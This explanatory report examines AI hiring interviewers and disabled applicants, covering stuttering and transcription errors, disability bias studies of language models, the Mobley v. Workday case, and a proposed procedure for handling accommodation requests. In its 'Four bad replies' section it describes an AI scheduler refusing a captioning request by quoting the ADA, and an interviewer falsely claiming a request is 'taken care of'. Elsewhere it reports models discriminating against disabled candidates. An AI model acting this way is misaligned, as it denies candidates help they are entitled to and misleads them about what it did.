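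If a voice interviewer cuts off a candidate who stutters, the scorer might receive only "A customer was angry about a late delivery, so I". If the scorer gives one point each for the problem, the action and the result, the candidate gets one point for an answer that deserved three. The rest of the sentence may also be recorded as part of the next answer and spoil it. A recruiter who reads only the transcript sees someone who trailed off and then misunderstood a question about shifts.

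The interruption may affect the rest of the interview too. In Toyin and colleagues' survey, most respondents who stutter said their stuttering increased sharply in high-pressure or formal situations. A candidate who has just been cut off also has to choose between talking over the new question and abandoning their unfinished answer.

Some systems check whether the words so far form a complete sentence before they end a turn. That would probably stop the system from cutting off this answer at "so I", but it wouldn't help if the block came after "late delivery", where the sentence could end. A human interviewer on a video call may see the stutter in the speaker's face as well as hear it.

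### How speech recognition handles stuttered words

Allbert and colleagues conclude that speech recognition affected the quality of micro1's interviews more than any other component, because transcription errors carry into every later step. The reasoning is plausible, but their results give little support to the conclusion. Only one pair of the five versions they compared differed in speech recognition alone, and those two scored 8.32 and 8.35 out of 10 for conversational quality. The researchers also removed filler words and corrected grammar before analyzing the transcripts, which could hide some of the effects of stuttering.

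Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *STEAMROLLER*. They tested three English speech recognition models on FluencyBank, a research collection of recordings of people who stutter, and then tried to repair the transcripts. Their system, also called STEAMROLLER, gives each transcript to three AI agents, which used the language model GPT-4o in this study, and each agent proposes a corrected version. Another agent either accepts one of the proposals or sends them back with comments, for up to three rounds. The system can then read the repaired text aloud in a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice.

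The researchers also asked 23 people who stutter to read a 150-word passage aloud. The word error rate fell in every case:

| Recordings | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| FluencyBank, Whisper-base model | 21.5% | 15.4% |
| FluencyBank, data2vec model | 27.1% | 14.6% |
| FluencyBank, wav2vec 2.0 model | 35.9% | 23.1% |
| Passage, 7 people with a mild stutter | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| Passage, 12 people with a moderate stutter | 23.5% | 16.9% |
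| Passage, 4 people with a severe stutter | 33.5% | 22.6% |

Only four of the 23 participants had a severe stutter. For them, errors in the passage fell from about 50 to 34, so more than one word in five was still wrong. All the participants read from a script, and interview answers may be harder to transcribe. However, all three recognition models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

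The error rate also depends on what the transcript is supposed to contain. If a candidate says "I, I, I led the team" and the software transcribes every word, the transcript matches what she said but has two more words than the four she intended, "I led the team", which counts as an error rate of 50% if the intended sentence is the standard. Some of STEAMROLLER's gain may therefore come from deleting repetitions, which is much easier than recovering words the software misheard.

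In Toyin and colleagues' survey, people who stutter generally preferred transcripts of what they meant to say, while speech pathologists wanted every repetition included because they use transcripts to assess patients. An employer should want the intended words, since repeating "I" has no bearing on whether someone can lead a team. But removing repetitions can change the meaning. If a candidate says "I managed twenty, twenty-five people", she may be stuttering or giving a range, and software can't reliably tell these apart.

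### What researchers study and what people need

Toyin and colleagues also reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech, published between 2010 and October 2025. Of these, 170 were about identifying stuttering, usually by classifying short clips as containing a stutter or not, or by type of stutter. People who stutter saw some value in this for their own practice, especially in tools that show when and where they stutter. Employers have no such use for it, and classifying applicants this way before a job offer is legally risky. The survey respondents wanted voice assistants to keep listening.

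Fewer than 20% of the papers reported any collaboration with people who stutter or speech-language pathologists. Most of that collaboration was on collecting and labeling data, and only seven papers involved either group in evaluating the results. This may help explain why the field has paid so much attention to labeling stutters. The survey is limited because it recruited through pathologists' networks and most of the respondents who stutter rated their stutter as mild to moderate. People with severe stutters may have more trouble with voice systems than these answers suggest.

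### What the Philippine hiring experiment found

In their Philippine experiment, Jabarian and Henkel randomized 67,056 eligible applications, assigning 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI group's lead in job offers carried through to job starts and retention:

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
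|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. One probable reason is that the AI was more thorough. Half of its interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of those conducted by humans.

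The August 2025 paper reports nothing about disability, accommodation requests or stuttering. Its applicant survey asked about gender discrimination but no other kind, and just 14% of those invited completed it. One applicant complained that the line kept cutting out and that the interviewer moved on before they had answered. The paper does not say whether that interviewer was the AI.

The researchers used a language model to sort interviews into types, and it classed 12% of AI interviews and 7% of human ones as "disengaged", meaning the applicant seemed unresponsive, distracted or uninterested. Some of these applicants may have been in the middle of a stuttering block when the agent moved on, although the paper gives no way to check.

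When recruiters reviewed AI interviews, they gave less weight to the interview score and somewhat more to a written English test than when they had done the interviews themselves. This might help applicants who stutter, since a good written test could partly make up for spoken answers that came across badly.

### Why the average cannot show how a small group fared

About 1% of adults stutter. If the same was true of these applicants, the AI group included about 400 people who stutter. Even if the AI interview had been so bad for them that none received an offer, the group's overall offer rate of 9.73% would have been only a tenth of a percentage point below the 9.83% rate for everyone else in it, and the AI group would still have come out well ahead.

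Asking every applicant about stuttering would not have solved the problem. The human group would have included about 136 people who stutter, and at the usual rate about 12 of them would have received offers. If the AI interview had halved their chances, about 17 of the 400 in the AI group would have received offers instead of 35. That would be a serious harm, but with so few offers, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference between the two groups' offer rates.

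The company could look for the cause directly. Its voice system records the timing of every utterance, including pauses and interruptions, so even without knowing who stutters, the company could count how often the agent started speaking before an applicant had finished.

In the abstract of their 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage partly to consistency, since its interviews varied less than those of many different recruiters. That consistency benefits most applicants, but an agent with a badly chosen silence limit will cut off an applicant who stutters in every interview, whereas someone who meets an impatient recruiter might get a patient one next time. This company was recruiting for 43 client accounts, so a single setting could affect the same person's applications to many employers.

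### What each remedy costs the candidate

Some remedies deal only with interruptions and others only with transcription errors:

| Remedy | Prevents interruptions? | Prevents transcription errors? | Main cost to the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer silence limit | Mostly | No | Slower conversation |
| Button to end the turn | Yes | No | One more thing to manage |
| Corrected transcript | No | Partly | Time and effort |
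| Human interviewer | Usually | Yes, if the interviewer does the scoring | Less choice of times |
| Typed answers | Yes | Yes | Longer interview that depends on writing |

Raising the silence limit from 0.8 to 4 seconds would have kept the system from cutting off the answer about the late delivery. It adds only 3.2 seconds after each answer, or about a minute over 20 answers. But some candidates may find the silences awkward, and a block can last longer than four seconds.

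If the candidate presses a button to end each answer, the system won't mistake a block for the end of the answer, however long the block lasts. On a phone call, a key on the keypad could serve as the button. The candidate has to remember to press it, and someone with limited use of their hands may need another method. The employer also has to remove any overall time limit on answers, or the system will still cut off people who need longer.

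Correcting the transcript is much more work. At the error rate that remained after repair for people with severe stutters, ten 150-word answers would contain about 340 mistakes. A candidate should not have to fix them all just after a stressful interview, and she cannot correct words that the system never recorded. It would be easier for her if a recruiter listened to the recording and used the transcript only as a guide.

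STEAMROLLER could in principle be used during the interview to replace the candidate's speech with fluent synthetic speech. It took an average of 3.8 seconds to process each segment of 50 to 100 words, and two participants thought the delay might disrupt spontaneous conversation. Seven felt the synthetic voice lacked warmth and didn't fully resemble their own. Some people may want this option, but an employer that expected candidates to use it would be asking them to hide their stutter.

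A human interviewer can wait through a block and ask about anything unclear, though not every recruiter will be patient. In the Philippine experiment, applicants who chose the AI could schedule the call whenever they liked, while those who chose a human had to work around a recruiter's calendar. Waiting for a recruiter may add little delay overall. Among remote applicants who started a job, the median time from application to first day was 19 days with a human interviewer and 22 with the AI, because recruiters took longer to review the AI interviews. If remote applicants did not choose in time, the AI agent telephoned to ask for their decision. Someone who stutters could have been hoping to avoid such a call, and a text message would have worked better.

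An applicant's choice of interviewer may also influence the employer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes research by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi on what employers can infer from that choice. In their model, weaker applicants tend to lose out when employers use this information. The research concerns ability and does not mention disability, but a candidate who chooses a human because of a stutter could be misjudged in the same way. Employers can prevent this by not telling recruiters which applicants made a choice. In the remote part of the Philippine experiment, recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the interviewer or been assigned one.

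Typed answers avoid both interruptions and speech recognition, but the candidate needs much more time, as D.K. would have. For a telephone support job, an interview with a patient human would show more about how well a candidate communicates with callers.

Companies that sell typed interviews often present them as good for disabled applicants in general. Sapia.ai's *AI myths and missed opportunities*, an undated brochure, promotes an untimed chat interview with five questions. It says that disabled people reach the hiring decision at the same rate as other groups, but the company's own figures don't support this:

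| Disability reported | Candidates | Progressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 832,123 | 78% |
| Neurodiverse | 10,881 | 81% |
| Deaf or hard of hearing | 2,518 | 75% |
| Blind or low vision | 2,545 | 74% |
| Physical | 2,766 | 66% |
| Dyslexia | 5,483 | 63% |
| Head injury, stroke or acquired brain injury | 441 | 61% |
| Intellectual | 2,523 | 57% |

Across all the disability categories in the brochure, including two not shown here, about 72% of candidates progressed. That is fairly close to 78%, but the rates for some groups were much lower. The dyslexia result is especially awkward because the brochure recommends untimed chat for this group. The format may be at fault, or these candidates may have applied for more competitive jobs. Sapia.ai doesn't say which jobs the figures cover or exactly what "progressed" means.

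None of the categories is for people who stutter. The brochure mentions a study of 595 disabled candidates, some of whom stuttered, that found "no major adverse impact flags". The candidates had several different disabilities, so the number who stuttered may have been very small. An employer considering the product for applicants who stutter should ask Sapia.ai how many candidates in the study stuttered and how many of them passed.

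## Disability that is disclosed to or inferred by AI scoring tools

A candidate who asks to type their answers, or to speak to a person because of a stutter, may reveal a disability. Whoever arranges the change needs to know what would help. The scoring tool doesn't need the request, and including it is risky because researchers have found that language models can treat candidates differently when a disability is mentioned. A scoring tool can also disadvantage disabled people who have disclosed nothing if it relies on a proxy, meaning information that can stand in for a disability, such as a gap in employment.

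### Candidates who differ only in disability

Much of the research on this question follows a 2024 study by Kate Glazko and colleagues. They had GPT-4 compare a résumé with a version that added disability-related achievements, such as a scholarship and a leadership award. The additions should have helped, but GPT-4 was biased against the résumés that included them. The study tested only GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

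In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked a language model to choose one of three candidates for a job. They gave it no résumés and told it that the candidates' qualifications, education and experience were equivalent. The candidates also had the same name, gender and race. They differed only in their answer to a question on many employers' application forms about whether the person has, or has ever had, a disability. One said yes, one said no and one declined to answer.

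The researchers repeated this with 320 first names, 16 occupations and three wordings of the instruction, and shuffled the candidates' order. They picked occupations, such as cashier and software developer, in which disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates. All five models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B) most often chose the candidate who said no.

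Declining to say whether they had a disability gave candidates little protection. Llama and Mistral chose the candidate who declined more often than the one who said yes, but GPT-4o mini was least likely to choose the candidate who declined. If an employer hides the answer only for people who say yes, the blank may therefore also count against them.

Kamruzzaman and Kim also asked the models to explain their choices. In one response, Mistral 7B preferred the candidate who had "built a career without needing accommodations" and might therefore be more adaptable. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice, but this one is worrying for anyone who asks for an accommodation because it treats needing one as a weakness.

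The forced choice probably makes the bias look more damaging than it would be in practice. Suppose a model rates the candidate who said no at 7.1 out of 10 and the other two at 7.0. If it had to pick one, it could pick that candidate every time, but a difference of 0.1 would rarely matter among real applicants with different work histories. The prompt also made disability prominent by including a long definition that listed dozens of conditions, from migraine to past cancer.

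Four of the five models were small by 2025 standards, and developers have since replaced all of them. The experiment is good evidence that a disclosure can change a model's choice when nothing else distinguishes the candidates. It cannot show how large the effect is in the scorers that employers use in late 2026, or even that the effect is always in the same direction.

In other experiments, Kamruzzaman and Kim compared disabled candidates of different races. The models' explanations for their choices often cited the value of diversity. Adding the disability also changed which race some models favored. Gemma switched from Hispanic to white candidates, and Llama from Asian to Black candidates. A disclosure might therefore help some disabled people and hurt others, and an employer that looked only at the average effect could miss both outcomes.

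### Stereotypes in generated hiring discussions

AI scoring tools often write comments as well as a score, and recruiters may read them. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied the language that models use about disabled candidates. They had six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, write conversations in which two hiring managers discussed a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. Most of the candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste. The researchers generated five conversations for each combination of 47 profiles, two jobs and six models, for a total of 2,820.

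The researchers looked for eight kinds of harm:

| Harm | What it means | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Treating everyone with a disability as alike | Being blind would make him more careful |
| Infantilization | Doubting a person's competence or independence | How would he keep an eye on the students? |
| Technoableism | Treating technology as a way to fix the person | She can keep up if she has the right tools |
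| Anticipated ableism | Giving weight to other people's possible prejudice | Parents may have doubts about a blind teacher |
| Ability saviorism | Offering help that nobody requested | We could hire an assistant for him |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring someone for being disabled | Her story would inspire the students |
| Superhumanization | Crediting someone with special powers | Autistic people have intense focus |
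| Tokenism | Valuing someone mainly for diversity | Hiring him would help our diversity goals |

At least one of these harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. The comparison group had only one profile, and therefore only 60 conversations, 26 of which contained a harm. That rate is oddly high for a prompt that mentioned no disability. The definitions may be broad, or the labels may include false alarms.

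GPT-5 labeled most of the conversations. The researchers checked its labels against those of human experts, and its accuracy varied by harm, from 0.75 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The gap between the two groups would still be large even with a generous allowance for mistakes.

However, the conversations were invented, and the researchers measured what the models wrote, not whether disabled candidates would have lost the job. Some of the stereotypes were flattering, such as Gemini 2.5's suggestion that an autistic developer might write "bug-free code", which could raise that person's score for a reason unrelated to their work. The prompts also gave only the candidate's disability and a few basic facts such as age and experience, so the models had little else to discuss. A scorer assessing a full interview might mention disability much less.

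Ability saviorism is the harm most closely related to accommodation requests. A deaf candidate who asks for written questions has already explained what would help. If the scorer's summary suggests that she would need an assistant at work, the recruiter gets a false impression of the cost of hiring her.

Ordinary content filters would not catch a remark like this. Phutane and colleagues ran the conversations through several widely used tools for detecting toxic language, including OpenAI's moderation system, and none flagged anything. The researchers trained their own detector, which developers could use when training an AI interviewer. Employers can guard against such remarks more simply by making sure the model that writes the comments never receives the request.

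### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

In the experiments, the researchers disclosed the disability to the models. But the best-known lawsuit over AI hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, is partly about software that may disadvantage disabled people whose disabilities were not disclosed to it.

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected for all of them. In one case, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that no person read the application.

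Mobley's rejections are also hard to interpret. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who applied for 100 jobs would have about a one in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. But if Mobley applied for jobs where only one application in 50 succeeded, the chance would be about 13%. His experience is a good reason to examine the software, but it does not establish why employers rejected him.

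In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal employment law didn't apply to it because it was only a software vendor (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin, 2024). She noted that the ADA and the other federal laws in the case define "employer" to include an employer's agents. An employer cannot escape liability by handing its hiring decisions to another company. Mobley alleged that employers had handed theirs to Workday, because an applicant could advance only by getting past its screening. If so, Workday was acting as the employers' agent, and applicants could sue it directly.

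A judge has to assume that the allegations are true when a defendant asks for an early dismissal, so Lin did not decide whether they were. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and found that he had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination. The case continued on the claim that the software had a disparate impact.

If the courts accept Lin's reasoning on the agent theory, a vendor that makes hiring decisions for an employer may be liable, along with the employer, when the vendor's system ignores an accommodation request.

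Mobley alleges that the personality tests and other assessments some employers required are likely to reveal mental health conditions, and that people with anxiety or depression are likely to do worse on them. His disability claim resembles the ACLU's complaint about Aon.

### Employment gaps as proxies

Jill Hughes, who joined the case later, is a cancer survivor with asthma. On March 6, 2026, Lin dismissed her disability claim but allowed her to revise it. HR Dive (2026) reported that Lin found "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs had explained how a personality test might pick up depression, but such a test is unlikely to reveal asthma. The lawyer Heather Bussing wrote in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that screening tools probably could not detect either of Hughes's conditions,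 though she expected similar arguments to succeed on different facts.

Three weeks later, the plaintiffs offered an explanation in a revised complaint, which alleges that the software uses information that often accompanies illnesses such as cancer, including gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On June 22, 2026, Lin let Hughes's claim proceed.

This ruling decided only whether Hughes had permission to add the new allegations. Lawyers at the firm Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that Workday objected only on that ground and did not argue that the allegations were too weak to support a claim. Lin decided that her earlier order had allowed them, so no court has yet ruled on whether the proxy theory is sound. News coverage made the ruling sound like a test of that theory. For example, Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face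 California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) accurately reported that Lin had refused to dismiss a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability, but this suggests a broader dispute.

Lin also let the plaintiffs' California claims go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held California law can make an agent liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. The plaintiffs allege that Workday builds and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to sue a California-based vendor under California law.

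Workday denies the allegations. In Allwork.Space's *Landmark Workday Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination Can Proceed, Judge Rules* (2026), a spokesperson said, "Our technology looks only at job qualifications". The company also told HR Dive that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify disability.

Even if that is true, it does not fully answer Hughes's claim, because a scorer can penalize the effects of a disability without identifying it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are disabled. Thirty percent of the disabled applicants and 10% of the others have a gap in employment of more than a year, and the scorer rejects everyone who has one:

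| | Disabled applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants | 100 | 900 |
| Rejected because of a gap | 30 | 90 |
| Share rejected | 30% | 10% |

Three quarters of the people the scorer rejects are not disabled, so a gap would be a poor way to guess who has a disability. But disabled applicants are three times as likely as other applicants to be rejected because of a gap. Deleting every mention of disability from the applications would not change these numbers.

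Few employers would write such a blunt rule today, but gaps can affect a score in less obvious ways. A scoring tool might give more weight to recent experience or add points for each year of work. If it is trained on data about an employer's existing staff, it might also associate success with an unbroken career. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' workforces, which Workday disputes.

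The plaintiffs still have to show that Workday's software does something of this kind. They are challenging three features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. A tool that compares lists of skills might ignore résumé gaps. The company's records and tests of the software could settle the question much better than either side's descriptions.

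### Where the lawsuit stands

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined a separate group for the age claims. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the age group.

Workday argues that it made none of the decisions the plaintiffs are challenging. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and each chooses which features to turn on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the age group.

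One of its arguments is that the plaintiffs, in statements about their own applications, describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair criticism of the statements as evidence, but most applications fail anyway, so applicants would report many rejections from both groups even if the software was lowering some people's scores. Comparing the rates at which similar applicants advanced would be more informative.

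Lin will hear arguments on both requests on March 9, 2027. If she refuses to certify the classes, Hughes and the other plaintiffs could still pursue their own claims, but an applicant would have much less reason to bring such an expensive case alone.

### Keeping requests away from the scorer

Employers can already prevent the most direct harm, a scorer marking someone down for asking for help. For example, a candidate in a live interview might say, "I have a hearing loss. Could you put the questions in writing?" The AI interviewer needs this information to change the format, and the person who handles accommodations needs a record of it. The system can save the exchange in a separate file that recruiters cannot open, and send the scorer only the interview questions and the candidate's answers.

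An accommodation request can't be kept from the scoring model if the same model conducts the interview and then scores it in the same conversation, because the request is still part of the model's input. The employer would have to score the interview in a new session, using a transcript with the request removed. In a system like micro1's, the request could also influence the questions that follow. A model that associated deafness with lower ability might ask easier questions, which would give the candidate fewer chances to show what she knew. Asking every candidate the same main questions would limit this risk.

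Requests that come in the middle of an answer are harder to separate from the answer itself. A candidate might say, "I ran a team of six, sorry, I'm deaf, could you type that last part, and we halved our error rate." The scorer should receive only the parts about the team of six and the lower error rate. Software could cut out the rest, but it might also remove part of the answer, so someone not involved in the hiring decision should compare the edited version with the original.

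The employer should not remove everything a candidate says about disability. A candidate may mention founding a support network for disabled colleagues as evidence of leadership, and deleting it would remove an achievement. A biased scorer might still rate the candidate lower for mentioning it, as GPT-4 did in Glazko's study. The employer can test for this bias on invented candidates before using the scorer on real ones.

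Before a recruiter relies on the score, somebody has to check that the candidate received the accommodation. The person who handles accommodation requests can do this and withhold the score if something went wrong. The recruiter then needs to know only that the interview is incomplete and that the candidate will get another chance.

### Signs of disability that remain

Removing the request does not remove its effects on the interview. If a candidate switches from speaking to typing halfway through, the scorer may receive text with different punctuation, no audio and much longer response times. Some of these signs are easier to remove than others:

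| What the scorer receives | What it may reveal | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long pauses or response times | A stutter or the use of a speech device | Leave out timing unless the job requires speed |
| Typed answers in a spoken interview | An accommodation | Let everyone type, and score only the text |
| A record of extra time | An accommodation | Keep it with the request |
| A blank answer to a disability question | A decision not to disclose | Leave the question out for everyone |
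| Dates of past jobs | Time off for treatment | Send skills and experience without dates |

Offering alternative interview formats to everyone helps because a candidate's choice of format then reveals less about disability. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 candidates type their answers as an accommodation and only five others type. There is an 80% chance that a candidate who types asked for an accommodation. If the employer offers typing to everyone and 200 other candidates choose it, the chance falls to about 9%. The disabled candidates have the same interview in both cases, but a scorer or recruiter can infer much less from the format.

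Scoring only the text removes the pauses, but typed answers may still be shorter and contain fewer filler words than speech. A scorer that rewards length would give a lower mark to someone who types slowly, even without information about whether the answer was typed. The employer could avoid this by scoring each answer against specific points, such as whether the candidate identified the customer's problem and solved it.

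Employment gaps are the hardest to deal with because they reduce a candidate's experience. Two accountants might both have qualified in 2014, but one has worked for 12 years, while the other took two years off for cancer treatment and has worked for ten. Removing the dates hides the gap, but if the scorer adds points for each year of experience, the second accountant still scores lower. If the job needs only five years of experience, the employer can set that as a minimum, which both accountants meet. If the employer wants to give extra credit for more, it should be able to show that people with 12 years do the job better than people with ten.

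## How an AI interviewer should recognize and answer a request

Keeping a request away from the scorer helps only if the AI interviewer recognizes it as one. This can be hard because disabled people often ask for what they need without naming a disability.

### How people ask

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the US about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they had given it. The researchers call this disclosure "by need rather than by name". One blind participant tells assistants to leave out asterisks, which clutter what a screen reader reads aloud. Another participant had told ChatGPT about their wheelchair to get ideas for accessible outings, but had never mentioned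 the condition they use it for.

An AI system can misjudge what someone needs even when they volunteer a diagnosis. Some participants named theirs, hoping they would not have to explain its effects. One told an assistant that they had spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting condition, and assumed it would know that they could not stand, but it warned them not to stand up too quickly.

Accommodation needs also depend on the interview format. A hard-of-hearing participant had never mentioned their hearing loss to an assistant because they typed their questions, but said they would be more likely to mention it in a spoken conversation. A candidate who needed no accommodation in a chat interview may therefore need one if the next stage is a call.

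Seven participants liked it when an assistant remembered their needs, because they didn't have to repeat themselves. But assistants also brought up stored facts when they weren't relevant. After one participant mentioned having caregivers, the assistant ended every reminder to drink water with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. Another participant wondered whether an AI company had quickly rejected them for an internship because of what they had told its assistant. Their only evidence was the timing, but an applicant in an AI interview has more reason to worry, since the employer owns the conversation. Half of the participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, partly because the assistant didn't judge them. Telling an AI interviewer probably wouldn't feel as easy, because the purpose of an interview is to judge the candidate.

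Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, spoke to 19 disabled job seekers, nine of whom had experience with AI interviews. One, who has periods of brain fog, relies on asking interviewers to clarify their questions but could not do this in an AI interview. Another, who has dyslexia, praised a human-led interview in which the employer sent the questions in advance and allowed five minutes between them. The researchers also showed participants a marketing video and explained how software can score faces and voices, so some of the criticism is about that description rather than the participants' own interviews.

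Some applicants request accommodations without mentioning a disability. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) studied recorded AI interviews through Reddit posts and conversations with 17 applicants, two of whom had ADHD. One of the two no longer discloses it because past accommodations had not worked or had backfired. This applicant asks to spread long interview rounds over several days and presents the request as a scheduling issue. An employer that helps only people who mention a disability would refuse this request.

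Some applicants never get the chance to ask for an accommodation. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, several of the 17 job seekers believed that software had rejected them before they could reach a person. One said she couldn't even get to the point of explaining how she does things differently. They were mostly describing résumé screening and had to guess how it worked. Still, one of the study's recommendations would help in interviews too: a visible and easy route to a person.

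*Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026), a report from the American Foundation for the Blind, analyzes survey answers from 362 recent job candidates, 251 of them disabled. Among those who described an automated test or interview, 10% of disabled candidates and 5% of non-disabled candidates ran out of time, and 15% of disabled candidates and 5% of non-disabled candidates had some other trouble. Each 5% represents only three people, so the true gaps could be much smaller or larger.

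In one account, a blind candidate took an English-speaking test that sternly warned against having other applications open, so the candidate closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. A sentence on the first page saying that screen readers were welcome would have prevented this. The report recommends giving candidates such information and a clear way to request accommodations before an automated assessment begins.

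### A request for written questions, step by step

The procedure recommended below combines what these job seekers described with the legal limits on employers. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

Suppose Maya applies for a job in which she would arrange furniture deliveries, mostly by email. Her first interview is a video call in which an animated avatar asks six questions aloud and allows two minutes for each answer. After the second question she says, "I read lips and your avatar's mouth doesn't match. Could I have the questions in writing?"

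The system first has to recognize this as an accommodation request. Maya doesn't name a disability, and her first sentence sounds like a complaint about the animation. Software that searched for words like "disability" or "accommodation" would miss it. A better rule is to treat a remark as a request if it asks for a change to the interview, or says that the candidate can't follow it or respond to it in its current form. In doubtful cases the system should take a few seconds to check with the candidate, who could lose the job if it misses a request.

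Next, the system has to pause the two-minute limit, any limit on the whole interview, and the timer that ends an answer after a silence. Otherwise Maya would spend her answer time getting access to the question.

The system then confirms what Maya needs: "I'll show everything I say as text, including follow-up questions. Will that work for you?" She can answer this without discussing her hearing. Asking whether she is deaf would not help the system display text, and US employers are not allowed to ask about disabilities before a job offer. The system should still confirm the request because it can be broader than it sounds. Maya might also want the avatar hidden, since mouth movements that don't match the words are distracting to someone who reads lips.

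The employer has already authorized the system to show questions as text to anyone who asks, so the system grants this part of the request immediately. This is easy because the language model writes each question before the speech software reads it aloud. The system displays the question and asks Maya whether she can see it. Intuit told D.K. that subtitles would be available, and a check like this would have revealed that they were missing.

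Maya also asks for a live captioner if she reaches the second interview, which is with a manager. The system can't book one, so it hands the request to Tom, who has the authority to approve and pay for one. He needs to know what she wants, when she needs an answer and how to reach her. A phone call would work poorly for Maya, who reads lips, so the system asks how she prefers to be contacted, and she chooses email.

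Before continuing, the system tells Maya, "Written questions are on. I can't book a captioner, but I've sent your request to Tom, who will email you by 5 p.m. tomorrow." It should say this only if the message has gone through and the employer has committed to the deadline. It shouldn't promise that Tom will agree. If the message fails, the system should tell her and give her Tom's address.

The accommodation record needs only three entries: show all questions and remarks as text, contact by email, captioner requested for second interview. It doesn't need to mention lip-reading or hearing loss. Maya's disclosure is still on the recording, and because there is evidence that a disclosure can bias a model, the employer has to remove it from what the scorer and recruiters receive. The resurfacing that Taheri and colleagues describe is a reason to limit the record to this application unless Maya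 wants it kept for later ones.

Finally, the interview resumes without a penalty. Maya gets the second question again with the full two minutes, because she couldn't follow it the first time. She answered the first question after trying to read the avatar's lips and may have misunderstood it, so the system should offer to repeat that one too. If she accepts, only her new answer should go to the scorer.

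### Four bad replies

The simplest bad reply is a refusal, such as "I can't change the interview format. Please answer the question." A refusal can also sound helpful. ERE's *The Hidden Cost of AI in Hiring* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes an AI scheduler that couldn't handle a request to move an interview from telephone to video so the candidate could have captions, and quoted the ADA instead of offering a solution. This is one speaker's anecdote, but the mistake is easy to imagine in a system that was given a legal policy to quote and no way to change a booking.

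A probing reply might be "Thank you for sharing that. How much can you hear?" This could be kind in ordinary conversation, but here Maya's answer would add information about her health to the recording without changing what the system should do. She might also feel she has to answer because she wants the job.

False assurance is probably the worst of the four. If the system says "No problem, that's all taken care of" and then reads the next question aloud, Maya loses time waiting for text that never appears. If it falsely says that a captioner is booked, she may not find out until the second interview. After a refusal, she would at least know she had to write to the employer.

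Pity can be just as unwelcome. An interviewer that says "I'm so sorry. It must be hard to interview with a hearing problem, and you're doing so well" is guessing at a diagnosis and praising the candidate for coping with it. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants objected more to an assistant's apologies than to its mistakes: "I don't want your apology, I want your advice." A brief "Sorry about the avatar" would be fine, because the avatar is what went wrong.

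### What the system can grant

A sensible approach is to let software approve accommodation requests but have only people refuse them. The ADA National Network's *A Guide to Requesting Reasonable Accommodations* explains that employers must consider each request case by case, which software would not be doing if it refused everything missing from a list. But an employer can safely approve some common requests in advance, since a quick approval harms nobody.

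The table is a recommended starting point, which each employer would have to adapt to the job:

| Request | What the system can do at once | When a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in writing | Show every question and remark as text | The interview assesses listening |
| A clearer question | Repeat it, or give a plainer version that the employer has approved | The candidate still can't follow it |
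| More time to answer | Extend or remove the limit | The job requires speed |
| A break | Stop the clock and save the interview | The candidate needs to continue another day |
| Typed answers | Open a text box and allow more time | The interview assesses speaking |
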